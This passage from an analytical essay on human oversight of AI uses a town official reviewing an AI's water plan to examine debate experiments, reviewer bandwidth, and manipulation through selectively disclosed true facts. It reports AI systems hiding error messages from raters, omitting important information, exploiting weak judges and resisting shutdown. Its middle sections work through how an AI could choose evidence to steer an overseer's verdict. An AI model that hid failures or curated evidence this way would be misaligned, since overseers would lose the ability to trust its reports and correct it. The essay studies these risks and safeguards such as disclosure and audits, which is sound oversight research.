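| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Both groups gained about seven percentage points in accuracy from debates between two copies of GPT-4o. Debates also misled people who were right at the start less often. Among those with mainstream views, 9% of debates turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 23% of conversations with a single adviser.

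Carro and colleagues chose little-known subjects and arranged for about half of their judges to begin with a mistaken general belief, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed. The judges then read a debate about a more specific question, such as whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only paid for early research. The gain of 16 points is large, but the final 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, so an official who was right about lead that often would still need another safeguard.

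The evidence on AI judges conflicts. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance, but Carro and colleagues found no comparable gain in most of their tests with weaker models. Rahman and colleagues reported that AI judges with human-like personas reached 78.5% after a debate, a higher score than the people reached. The two studies used different models and subjects, which may explain the difference. A model that gets 85% of the answers right before a debate also has less room to improve than a person who gets 41% right, and more correct answers that it could change to wrong ones. Until this is clearer, the town should not let a weaker AI judge the debate on the official's behalf.

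Both studies used factual questions, so they support using debate to find out whether lead will reach the taps, but they give much less support for using it to decide whether the official should accept higher bills to prevent that. The researchers also had not trained their debaters to win. Carro and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which training against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's mistakes.

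A town council could judge the debate together, and the weighted vote did better than single judges. But discussion among the judges carries a risk. When Carro and colleagues put similar AI judges in a group, a minority with the right answer gave way more often than a minority with the wrong one, even when the correct judges had been more confident. In diverse groups, minorities with the wrong answer gave way more often.

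The debates in Carro and colleagues' experiments were also short. Each AI had three turns of at most 100 words, so a judge read no more than 600 words about a single question. The official has a week to consider the case for the water plan, which involves hundreds of questions.

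## How much a human can take in from a superhuman AI

Even if every fact in the official's file is true and relevant, there may be too many for her to weigh. Brandt noticed this problem in his own theory, which asks people to choose with all the relevant facts vividly in mind. In a passage quoted in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, he admits that people cannot get everything "adequately, or even equally, before the mind at the same time". He thinks they should try their best and accept that the "finite capacity of our minds" keeps them from being ideally rational.

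Piper replies that Brandt can't say what such people have missed, because his causal test counts any fact that had no effect on them as irrelevant. To say that the official overlooked the thirty-first of forty facts, Brandt would need a separate standard for how well she must have a fact in mind, and Piper finds none in his theory.

Brandt could answer that she never really took the fact in, like the drinker who had only read about his liver, and the AI could check by questioning her. But this answer works only for one fact at a time. News that a main road will close for a month may make her less keen on the plan if she reads it by itself, but have no effect if she reads it with thirty-nine other facts. Brandt's test gives no reason to prefer either reaction.

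The other relevance tests have trouble with long files too. The value-of-information formula assumes that the principal makes the best use of whatever she learns, so it can overvalue the four-hundredth fact, when she is too overloaded to use it well. A list of what the AI relied on could run to hundreds of facts. Courts have warned against burying people in trivial information, but that warning doesn't help when every fact in the file matters.

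### Time, concepts and attention

How much the official can take in depends on how long she has to read, which concepts she understands, and how many things she can weigh together. A summary reduces the reading time but doesn't help with the other two.

A principal who reads 250 words a minute for forty hours will get through 600,000 words, or about 1,200 pages. An AI that has run thousands of simulations could easily produce a hundred times as much, but it could also cut that material to whatever length she has time for.

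Suppose the summary says that the well water has a higher ratio of chloride to sulphate, which speeds up corrosion where lead pipes join copper ones. She can read this in ten seconds and still not know what to make of it. The AI could instead write that the well water will draw lead out of old pipes. She would understand that, but she would have to take the AI's word for it because she couldn't judge the reasons.

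Programmers have the same difficulty when they review each other's code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites research at Microsoft in which reviewers' main difficulty was understanding the change, and notes that to understand it they need knowledge the change does not contain. In another study it cites, the share of useful comments a reviewer made rose over their first year, presumably as they learned the project.

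Suppose, finally, that the summary is one page of twenty plain sentences about lead, bills, floods, roadworks and so on. The official has time to read them and understands each one. She still has to decide what they imply together, and any two of the twenty facts might affect each other, which makes 190 pairs to consider. She could easily read about the chemical shortages and the lead without connecting them. If the AI makes the connection for her, it does some of the weighing she was supposed to do.

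Code reviewers also do worse when they have more to consider at once. The share of useful comments fell as a change touched more files. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that mixing unrelated changes makes reviewers more likely to miss the critical ones. It also cites a study of the Mozilla project in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in code that was then approved.

### When leaving something out helps

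Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020), in *Attention Management*, show that extra facts can hurt even when the reader is free to skip them and the adviser only wants to help. In their model, both care about how good the decision is, but the reader also cares about the effort of taking in information.

They prove that telling her everything is best in every decision problem if there is only one issue, meaning two possible states of the world, such as the plan working or failing. All information is then about which of the two states is true, so whatever she takes in helps. With three or more states, she also chooses which aspects to learn about. She may choose ones that take little effort but don't help the decision much, and the adviser can sometimes prevent this by withholding information.

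*Optimal Attention Management* (2020), by the same three economists, solves a case with three states. We can adapt it to the water plan. Suppose the official must set a budget for replacing old pipes, and the right budget is low (−1), medium (0) or high (1), each with a probability of one third. She can choose any number a from −1 to 1. If the right budget is θ, the damage from her error is

(a − θ)²

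Her effort depends on how far the information moves her beliefs:

κ × Σ(vᵢ − μᵢ)²

Here μᵢ is the probability she gives state i before reading, vᵢ is the probability she gives it afterwards, and κ is how costly she finds attention. Suppose κ = 1, and the AI has survey data that would settle the question. Four of the things she could take from the data are:

| What she takes in | Average error | Average effort | Total |
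|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| The exact answer | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| A rough lean towards low or high | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Whether the right budget is high | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

If the AI gives her all the data, she learns only the rough lean, which has the lowest total of anything she could learn. This rules out one extreme, and she sets the budget at 2/3 or −2/3. When the right budget is medium, she leans one way or the other at random and makes a large error.

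If the AI gives her only the data on whether the right budget is high, she can no longer get the rough lean. Her best option is now to read everything she is given, since its total of 0.50 is lower than the 0.67 for learning nothing. Although she has less information, she gives it more attention, so her average error falls by a quarter, from 2/9 to 1/6.

This result assumes that the AI wants the decision she would want and knows what she believes beforehand. It also assumes that she knows what kind of data she is getting, so the AI is not deceiving her. Finally, it assumes that the effort comes from changing her mind, however few words the message takes. That last assumption fits an official who has to be convinced by a survey, but not one who would simply believe the sentence "the right budget is high".

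The AI must also know κ, which measures how hard she finds it to attend to data. If κ were 0.4, she would study all the data and make no error, so withholding some of it would raise her average error from 0 to 1/6. If κ were above 2, she would learn nothing no matter what the AI did. An AI that overestimates κ could therefore make her decision worse by withholding data in an attempt to help.

Withholding data also makes her worse off by her own measure, since her total rises from 0.44 to 0.50. This is easier to justify for an official than for a private person, because her errors harm the town, while she bears only the effort. A bigger problem is that withholding data stops helping if she can ask for the rest, since she would then go back to the rough lean. But she may need a list of what the AI left out to discover something like the burial ground. The designers have to decide whether to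 worry more about her inattention or the AI's ignorance of what she cares about.

### Overseers who see only a few words

Another response to limited bandwidth is to divide the judgement among many overseers. In iterated amplification, Christiano's training scheme, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones for AI assistants to answer. A new AI then learns to do what the person and the assistants did together, and copies of it become the assistants in the next round.

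In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders (2018) noticed that discussions of this scheme described two kinds of overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer has between fifteen minutes and a day, and can examine as much material as that time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer sees only inputs from a fixed, finite set. Christiano speculated that a set of 10⁸ inputs would probably be safe and that one of 10³⁰ probably would not. Saunders calculated that these sizes correspond to about 10 and 38 words of typical English.

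The limit is so tight because some inputs, such as blackmail or a misleading philosophical argument, might corrupt an overseer. A corrupted copy could pass the same input on to other copies, and the risk grows as more copies work on a problem. If the set of inputs is small enough, designers can try to verify that none of them corrupts the overseer. They could even record the overseer's response to each input and replace the overseer with a table of those responses.

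The overseer's understanding is limited in the same way. Saunders reports Wei Dai's point that people use implicit knowledge when they see a whole task, and that not all of this knowledge can be broken into pieces. Christiano accepts that an overseer who sees a text in small pieces will translate it less well, but thinks she could learn to use a human translator's work safely. He is more optimistic about recognizing pictures. He tried a game in which two debaters argue about what an image shows. A debater might support "it's a cat" with "it has pointy ears", then support that with claims about lines and angles, until the judge can settle the dispute by looking at a single pixel. He found that the honest debater could win quite easily, though a person recognizes a cat very differently.

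With the water plan, one overseer might learn that the chemical store has run out twice, and another that a missed dose lets lead into the water. A third can combine the two facts only if somebody has foreseen that they belong together. An experienced engineer might sense that something was wrong with the plan as a whole, but never sees all of it. This is awkward for the partial-information standard, because nobody judges the plan as a person normally would.

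Splitting a question can also change it. In Saunders's example, "What action does the user want me to take?" is replaced by one question about the user's values and another about which action is best by those values. The answer would then be the best action according to an approximate model of the user, and that model might leave out the burial ground.

Researchers still split tasks to make them easier to oversee. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) groups iterated amplification with a 2021 project that summarized whole books in stages with human feedback. Debate also relies on splitting tasks. But according to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), it is still an open question which tasks can usefully be split.

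*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains part of the difficulty. To find out whether an AI is scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims), people must judge, among other things, how relevant a particular experiment is. Experts may disagree about this even when it is the only question they have to answer. Splitting the task into pieces still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but the overseers then need a relevance test for the pieces.

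### How well people check AI work

Recent experiments measure how well people check AI work, though on material much shorter and easier than a water plan. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 24 people, most of them professionals, checked a model's answers to 15 reasoning questions. The answers were 42 to 150 words long. The researchers made seven answers wrong by changing the conclusion but not the reasoning, so a careful reader could have spotted the mismatch.

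People caught an estimated 25% of the wrong answers when the text was short, 54% when it was of medium length and 31% when it was long. These figures are rough because there were only seven wrong answers across the three lengths. Even at medium length, people missed nearly half of the errors in texts they could read in a minute.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether people need the original source in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. They gave each of 162 people 15 AI-generated answers about articles on threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three passages that best matched each answer, and a third saw an AI's explanation of the answer. The last column below is estimated from the accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

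| Help | Seconds per answer | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 86% | 72% | about 74% |
| Three passages | 33 | 83% | 65% | about 81% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 81% | 87% | about 40% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but the groups made very different errors. People who read AI explanations accepted nearly all the right answers and most of the wrong ones. The test put the explanations at a disadvantage, because the researchers told the AI to justify each answer but told readers that it would check the answer. An AI that honestly checked the answers would presumably do better, though one trained to get its plans approved might well write the same way.

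The kind of help made little difference to accuracy on simple facts, such as where a study took place. But people with AI explanations were significantly less accurate than people with the full text on answers that drew together material from across an article. Most of what the official needs to know about the water plan has to be drawn together in the same way.

AI help has worked better when the reader's main problem is finding the relevant information. Los Angeles court attorneys spend about four minutes on each debt case in which the defendant has not responded, checking more than a dozen legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, gave 66 law students such files, which average about 55 pages. An AI recommended a verdict on each requirement and cited the lines that supported it. Students with this help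 were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement, and the gains were largest where they would otherwise have had to search many documents. Their task was easier than the official's because the law had already specified what was relevant.

Worledge and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment with 206 law students in which highlighting the important passages of a legal complaint cut the time needed by 30% without a measurable loss of quality. AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Unlike a summary, which replaces the original, highlighting shows readers where to look in it.

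*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that a person who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer may always defer to the AI. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this with people who checked sentences written by Google's Gemini models. On 280 sentences about which an AI checker was unsure, the researchers compared nine kinds of help with none. The only kind that significantly improved overall accuracy was to show people the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict:

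| | No help | Search results and quotations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| Accuracy when the AI's verdict was wrong | 61.5% | 64.0% |

People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did even better when the AI was right, at about 86%, but significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. In a later round, when people had become better at the task, quotations no longer helped, and showing people everything, including the AI's verdicts and confidence, made them less accurate than having no help. An official's briefing might therefore need to change as she learns.

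Critiques by a second AI are supposed to save people's attention, but their record is mixed too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier studies in which such critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but sometimes described problems that did not exist. The AAAI, an AI research society, tried AI reviews of papers submitted to its 2026 conference. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), people valued the reviews for catching technical mistakes that human reviewers had overlooked, but also complained that they were too long and gave everyone more work.

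The amount of AI work may also affect whether anyone reviews it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects, where 17% of proposed code changes had traces of AI use by the end of the study. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes without these traces. The rate for changes with them was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may explain it. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code also declined.

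Less scrutiny did not clearly lead to more defects at the one company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026). Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix within a week of an AI-written change than within a week of other changes, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. They seem to have been busier in general after AI-written changes, though the study could not link bug fixes to the changes that introduced the bugs.

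The official could save her attention for the questions on which the AI is unsure. Jain and colleagues tried this with their full set of 1,918 sentences. The AI alone judged 87.7% correctly. When people decided the 280 doubtful cases (15% of the set) by majority vote, the combined accuracy was 89.3%, or 91.3% if they also saw the search results and quotations.

But these figures also imply that nobody checked about 125 of the AI's 236 errors, because they were in sentences it was confident about. An AI that used this method for the water plan would bring the official the questions it was unsure about. If it was confident that she would not care about the burial ground, it would settle that question without her.

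## How true facts can be selected to manipulate

An AI that decides what the official reads can lead her to the wrong verdict without writing a false sentence. Suppose the water plan is either sound or flawed, and she initially thinks the two are equally likely. The AI has run ten independent tests. A sound plan passes each test with probability 0.8, and a flawed plan with probability 0.4. The plan passed four. The AI puts three of those passes in her file and leaves out the other seven results.

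A pass is twice as likely if the plan is sound, and a failure is three times as likely if it is flawed. What she should conclude from the file depends on how she thinks the AI chose its contents:

- If she takes the three passes for a random sample, the odds that the plan is sound are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, so she is 89% confident.
- If she knows that the AI shows three passes whenever it has them, the file tells her only that at least three tests passed. That is almost certain for a sound plan and has an 83% chance for a flawed one, so she should be about 55% confident.
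- If she sees all ten results, the odds are 2⁴ to 3⁶, or 16 to 729, so she is 2% confident.

A more careful AI would include a failure. Five tests of a sound plan would typically produce four passes and one failure, and an official who took those results for the complete record would be 84% confident that the plan was sound. Gao (2022), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, proves that a sender who has a lot of data and wants to persuade a wary reader does best by dropping results until the rest look like natural data from a better state of affairs. Gao points out that a reader can more easily check that data are real than that they are complete. The main clue to completeness is how much data the sender shows, but that is a poor guide when an AI can run thousands of simulations, discard most of them and still show a large number.

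### A judge who knows the rule

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that knowing how the AI selects its evidence is not enough to protect the official. In the paper's example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict, and the judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate, for instance which forensic tests to order, and must report the result honestly.

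With no investigation the judge would acquit everybody, and with a perfect one she would convict 30%. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so for three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Investigation points to guilt | Investigation points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
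| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

When the investigation points to guilt, the chance of guilt is 50%, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. Her beliefs are correct on average, since she assigns a 50% chance of guilt to 60% of defendants and no chance to the rest, which averages to 30%.

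She reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone. The investigation therefore has no value to her as information, even though it changes her verdict in most cases. Its result would be highly relevant under the causal test but would score zero under the value-of-information test.

The water AI could do the same by choosing which simulations to run. The official's payoffs were 10 for a plan that works and −8 for one that fails, so she should approve whenever the chance of success is at least 4 in 9. Suppose only 20% of the plans that reach her are sound. The AI designs a check that every sound plan passes, along with 31% of the flawed ones. A pass raises the chance of success to the 4 in 9 she needs, so she approves the 45% of plans that pass.

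She can resist this by demanding better evidence than her payoffs strictly require. If the AI always designs the weakest check that will satisfy her, the results are:

| Chance of success she insists on | Plans approved | Her expected gain per plan |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | 45% | 0 |
| 80% | 25% | 1.6 |
| 100% | 20% | 2 |

She has to keep to her standard even when the AI brings her a plan that has a 60% chance of success and is worth approving by her own payoffs. If the AI expects her to give in, it has no reason to run a better check. If no check can reach 80% certainty, she will turn down every plan.

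Kamenica and Gentzkow also find that when the prosecutor's method is optimal, the judge is certain of innocence whenever she acquits and barely persuaded of guilt whenever she convicts. If, over a long series of decisions, every plan the official rejects turns out to be hopeless and the plans she approves fail about as often as she could tolerate, someone may be designing the evidence to steer her.

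### When suspicion forces the facts out

The prosecutor cannot hide a result after getting it. An AI that can hide results but cannot fake them may have less power than the prosecutor, because the official can assume the worst about anything missing. Suppose the AI ran ten tests and four passed. The official knows that it ran ten and could show her all of them, and she counts every missing result as a failure. If the AI shows three passes, she infers seven failures and is 0.4% confident. Showing the fourth pass raises her confidence to 2%, so the AI shows it. Hiding the six failures gains nothing, because she has already counted them.

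Economists call this unravelling. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proves it for a salesman who may conceal facts about a product but may not misstate them, and credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument. If buyers assumed that undisclosed products were of average quality, sellers with better products would disclose. The average quality of the rest would fall, and the best remaining sellers would then disclose too. This would continue until buyers took silence to mean that the product was as bad as it could be.

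The argument requires that the salesman can show everything. In a second version of the model, the buyer can take in only k of the salesman's N facts, and Milgrom proves that reporting the k most favourable ones is then a stable strategy for the salesman. The official is in the buyer's position if she has time for only three test results. However suspicious she is, three passes still leave her at 55%, because an AI with a sound plan would send her the same file.

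She must also know how much evidence exists. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes several models in which unravelling fails because the sender's amount of evidence is uncertain and the sender cannot prove that there is no more. Suppose the AI reports every pass and no failures, the official knows this, and her file contains four passes. Her confidence should then depend on how many tests she thinks the AI ran:

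| Number of tests | Confidence that the plan is sound |
|---|---|
| Four | 94% |
| Four or ten, equally likely | 60% |
| Ten | 2% |

Unravelling can also fail because the official can only approve or reject. Milgrom's salesman always gains by proving that the product is a little better, because the buyer then buys a little more. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) points out that this is often not true when the reader has only a few options. Suppose a plan's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the official approves if she expects at least 0.6. Whenever the quality is above 0.2, the AI truthfully reports that it is above 0.2 and nothing more. Such plans average 0.6, so she approves 80% of all plans, though only 40% are good enough. An AI with an excellent plan has no reason to say more, because she is approving it anyway. The official could prevent this by announcing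 beforehand that she will treat every vague claim as the worst case it allows.

The cost of disclosure is a smaller obstacle. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that this cost stops unravelling only if it can exceed what the sender would gain, and an AI can usually add a test result to a file for almost nothing. A more serious difficulty is that the official can't tell which missing facts would count against the AI's preferred verdict unless she knows what that verdict is.

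### Training on what the overseer sees

An AI can learn to select facts in this way without anyone intending it. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of their behaviour, but the raters often see only part of it. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what such training rewards. In one example, an assistant installs software and a person rates it after reading a log. The assistant can keep error messages out of the log. When the log doesn't mention a program, the rater can't tell whether the assistant hid a failed installation or never attempted one. Unless she suspects hiding strongly enough, she rates a log with no errors above one that shows an error, and the assistant learns to hide its errors.

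The general result follows from simple accounting. Let J be the average real value of the assistant's behaviour and J_obs its average value as it appears to the rater. Then

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

where E⁺ is how much the rater overestimates on average and E⁻ is how much she underestimates. Training on ratings maximizes J_obs. If the behaviour that looks best is not the behaviour that is best, it has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best behaviour, so the left side of the equation is larger for it. Its E⁺ must therefore be larger or its E⁻ smaller.

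Lang and colleagues call the increase in E⁺ deceptive inflation. They call the decrease in E⁻ overjustification, because the assistant gives up real value to look as good as it is. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work was good, leaving no time to plan the next week's. An AI trained on officials' approvals could fail in either way, by leaving failed tests out of its files or by choosing a worse plan because that plan's merits are easier to demonstrate.

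Lang and colleagues assume that what the rater sees depends only on what happened. Their analysis therefore leaves out AIs that report their own results to people, as the water AI does when it writes the file. Such an AI has even more opportunity to look good.

Developers who know what the rater believes when she reads each log could try to correct for what she cannot see by working backwards from her ratings to her values. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations in which ordinary training never found the best behaviour. The correction found it in three, though they attribute one of these successes to luck. But in the error-hiding example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant had arranged to hide errors. Developers therefore cannot learn from any number of ratings how much the rater would mind the hiding, even if they know exactly what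 she believes.

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) make the correction more realistic. The earlier method needed a probability for every possible sequence of events, which nobody has in mind. They instead represent the rater's beliefs by a list of features she cares about and how strongly she thinks each is present. In one case, people watching a video praised a robot hand for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. If the developers know that the raters believed the hand had grasped the ball, they can treat the praise as praise for grasping. Similarly, if the official approves the plan believing it will cause no lead problem, the AI should learn that she wants a plan that causes no lead problem, not that she likes this one.

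Lang and Forré prove that this recovers the person's values if her beliefs about what she sees cover enough different combinations of features. They also show that the model of her beliefs need not be exact, and suggest building one from a large AI model's internal representations, though they have not yet tested this. Such a model would also give the AI a detailed account of what the official fails to notice, which a manipulator would want to know.

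### A well-meaning assistant that hides things

An AI that withholds facts from the official is not necessarily working against her. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) shows this by studying an assistant that has exactly the same goals as its user, though it may not know all of them.

In one example, the user asks her computer for a list of available versions of a program. Only some are compatible with her other software, and only the assistant knows which. It cannot send her a message, but it can remove items from the list. Its best option is to remove every incompatible version, so that any version she picks will work. Any single removal leaves her with less information. But if she knows the assistant's rule, she learns more from the short list than from the full one, because she can tell which versions are compatible.

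Emmons and colleagues prove that the assistant never has to hide anything if it can send its user unlimited messages that take her no time or effort to read and understand. They doubt that this solves the problem in practice, since messages take time and people misunderstand them. An assistant may also hide details to make a decision easier for a user who makes mistakes, much as withholding some of the survey data improved the official's budget.

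In another of their examples, which is more troubling, a user is choosing between two computers for a job, both designed for ordinary processing. The assistant will later have to choose between ordinary and graphics computers for her, so it makes one of these two look as if it is designed for graphics to learn which kind she prefers. It is trying to serve her interests, but it still shows her something false. It wouldn't need to do this if she could tell it her preferences and it could tell her what it knows. The official should therefore be able to state her priorities to the AI, if only to remove one of its reasons for experimenting on her.

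An AI may also withhold facts because other people will read the file. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) proves that in some contests an AI can help the side it defends by revealing part of what it knows to both sides, but not by revealing everything. This could apply if the contractor will read the official's file before the two agree on a price.

Later work has made assistants of this kind more practical. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trained one to help people build structures in Minecraft without telling it what they wanted to build, and people rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant. The paper argues that this approach removes the incentive to deceive, because the assistant succeeds by achieving the person's real goal and not by earning a good rating. This helps more with the hidden error messages than with the program list, where the assistant has the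 right goal and hides things anyway. The method also needs an accurate model of how people respond, and an assistant with a poor model could hide the wrong things. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a finding that private information can lead even well-aligned agents to resist being shut down.

So an omission is weak evidence about the AI's motives. The AI may have left out a failed test because it wanted the official's approval, or because it knew that the test equipment was broken.

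### Persuasion by facts

The official in the ten-test example reasons perfectly once she knows the rule. Experiments with real people show how far an AI can shift their opinions with one-sided facts. The largest, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), consisted of three studies with 76,977 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The models argued for assigned positions, and people rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to them.

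Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, more than with any other strategy the researchers tried, including storytelling and moral appeals. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only about 0.4 points. In a follow-up with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

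Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, and the models that made the most claims tended to be less accurate. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims do not seem to explain why the models were persuasive. Telling one model to make things up increased its share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 percentage points without making it significantly more persuasive. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

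An AI limited to true statements would therefore probably keep most of its power to persuade. The experiments do not show how much of that power comes from leaving things out, because the researchers did not compare one-sided facts with a balanced set. They also measured political opinions, which often have no correct answer, so we cannot say how many people ended up further from the truth. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a similar result from a trial with more than 2,000 participants. About six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

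There is less direct evidence about omission. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) classified persuaders' tactics and found misleading statements in 36.6% of conversations with language-model persuaders and 24.6% of those with human persuaders. The category combines omissions with misleading facts, misdirection and other tactics, so there is no separate figure for omissions. Raters often disagreed about what belonged in it. Their agreement was 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which suggests that people find it hard to recognize a misleading omission even when they are looking for one. Models may also omit information when nobody has asked them to persuade. Lang and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2024 report that its o1 model sometimes knowingly omitted important information.

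### Briefing and manipulation

Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information, which covers both an honest briefing and the prosecutor's investigation. Checking for false statements would not distinguish manipulation from an honest briefing, since every statement about the ten tests was true. Checking for omissions would not work either, since every file short enough to read leaves something out.

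The difference lies partly in what the AI would have shown if the facts had been different. If an AI always reports the first three tests, whatever their results, and four of the ten tests pass, there is a 1 in 30 chance that the first three all pass. The official would then read the same file and be just as wrong, but through bad luck. The AI that looked for passes would have shown her different tests if any of these three had failed. Nobody can tell from the file alone which of these AIs wrote it.

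But the prosecutor would also have reported the opposite result honestly. The problem is that the investigation is designed to get convictions and doesn't make the judge's verdicts any more accurate. Whoever selects facts for a briefing should therefore meet two conditions. They choose facts and tests because these are likely to improve the decision by the official's own values, and they would report the results whichever way they came out. An assistant that removes every incompatible program from a list meets both conditions. Making one computer look like another may improve later decisions, but it fails a more basic requirement of honesty.

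The official can't treat feeling free to decide as evidence that she hasn't been manipulated. Ji argues that people can have many options and feel no pressure while an AI system shapes which options look realistic or responsible. After reading forty true facts and asking six questions, the official may feel independent even if the selection of facts steered her decision.

Wei Dai doubts that software could make the distinction automatically. In one example, an attacker tells an AI to talk with someone over a long period and convert them to an ideology without raising suspicion. A defensive AI could flag messages that the apparent sender would not naturally write. But people do change their minds, and a filter that treated unexpected opinions as signs of an attack would discourage them from expressing new ones. Moral debate would then depend on what the filters let through. The attacker's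 argument might also rest on a philosophical mistake that neither the target nor the target's AI can detect.

Christiano replied that recognizing a manipulative message takes about as much skill as writing one. Suppose an attacker's AI drafts many messages and sends the one that pushes hardest towards its conclusion. An equally capable defender can predict that message's effect just as well, and after a few such messages it will notice that the errors are consistently in the same direction. But Christiano added that the defender never sees the drafts the attacker discarded, so it may not be able to tell whether a message is persuasive because its argument is good or because the attacker selected it for persuasiveness.

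The same difficulty arises when an official receives three passing tests and the other seven are left out. Christiano thought it would arise only when the right conclusion depends on something that other people know but the target and the target's AI do not. This gives little reassurance to an official whose only AI ran the tests, but it suggests that she should try to obtain the discarded material as well as study what she has received.

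### Testing the safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to make the AI disclose its selection rule. Emmons and colleagues prove that a user who knows the assistant's rule and how the situation works can form accurate probabilities even when the assistant hides things from her. Lang and colleagues note that ratings would stop rewarding appearances if raters reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the assistant behaved. In the ten-test example, disclosure lowers the official's estimate from 89% to 55%. This removes her false confidence but leaves her far from the 2% she would reach with all the results. Disclosure would not help the prosecutor's judge, who knew the rule from the start.

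Real people may not adjust as much as they should. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss political issues with models that were trying to change their minds. Some first read a warning that such models may try to persuade them and may present information selectively. Opinions shifted by an average of about 8 points without the warning, and the warning reduced that shift by 48%. Telling people which side the model would argue for had no detectable further effect.

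A few sentences that halve the effect are useful, but in the ten-test example the correct adjustment removes nearly nine-tenths of it. People seem to apply a rough discount instead of working out what the rule implies. This could also make the official too sceptical of an honest AI. The AI should therefore do the arithmetic for her and tell her that it would have found three passes for 83% of flawed plans.

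Random audits recover some of what disclosure leaves out. Suppose an auditor draws tests at random from the seven that the AI omitted. Six of those failed, so even a single draw has an 86% chance of finding a failure, and two draws are certain to find one. An official who knows the AI's rule should then conclude:

| What she has seen | Confidence that the plan is sound |
|---|---|
| Three passes chosen by the AI | 55% |
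| The same, plus one failure drawn at random | 30% |
| The same, plus two failures drawn at random | 14% |
| The same, plus three failures drawn at random | 6% |
| All ten results | 2% |

Three random results therefore bring her close to the truth. The AI may also include the failures from the start if it expects an audit. But the auditor needs a complete record of the tests, and the AI must not be able to edit that record. Audits also work much better when the omitted facts resemble each other. If the AI left out 10,000 facts and only one concerns the burial ground, a random draw of 100 has a 1% chance of including it. And an audit would not have exposed the prosecutor, who reported everything the investigation found.

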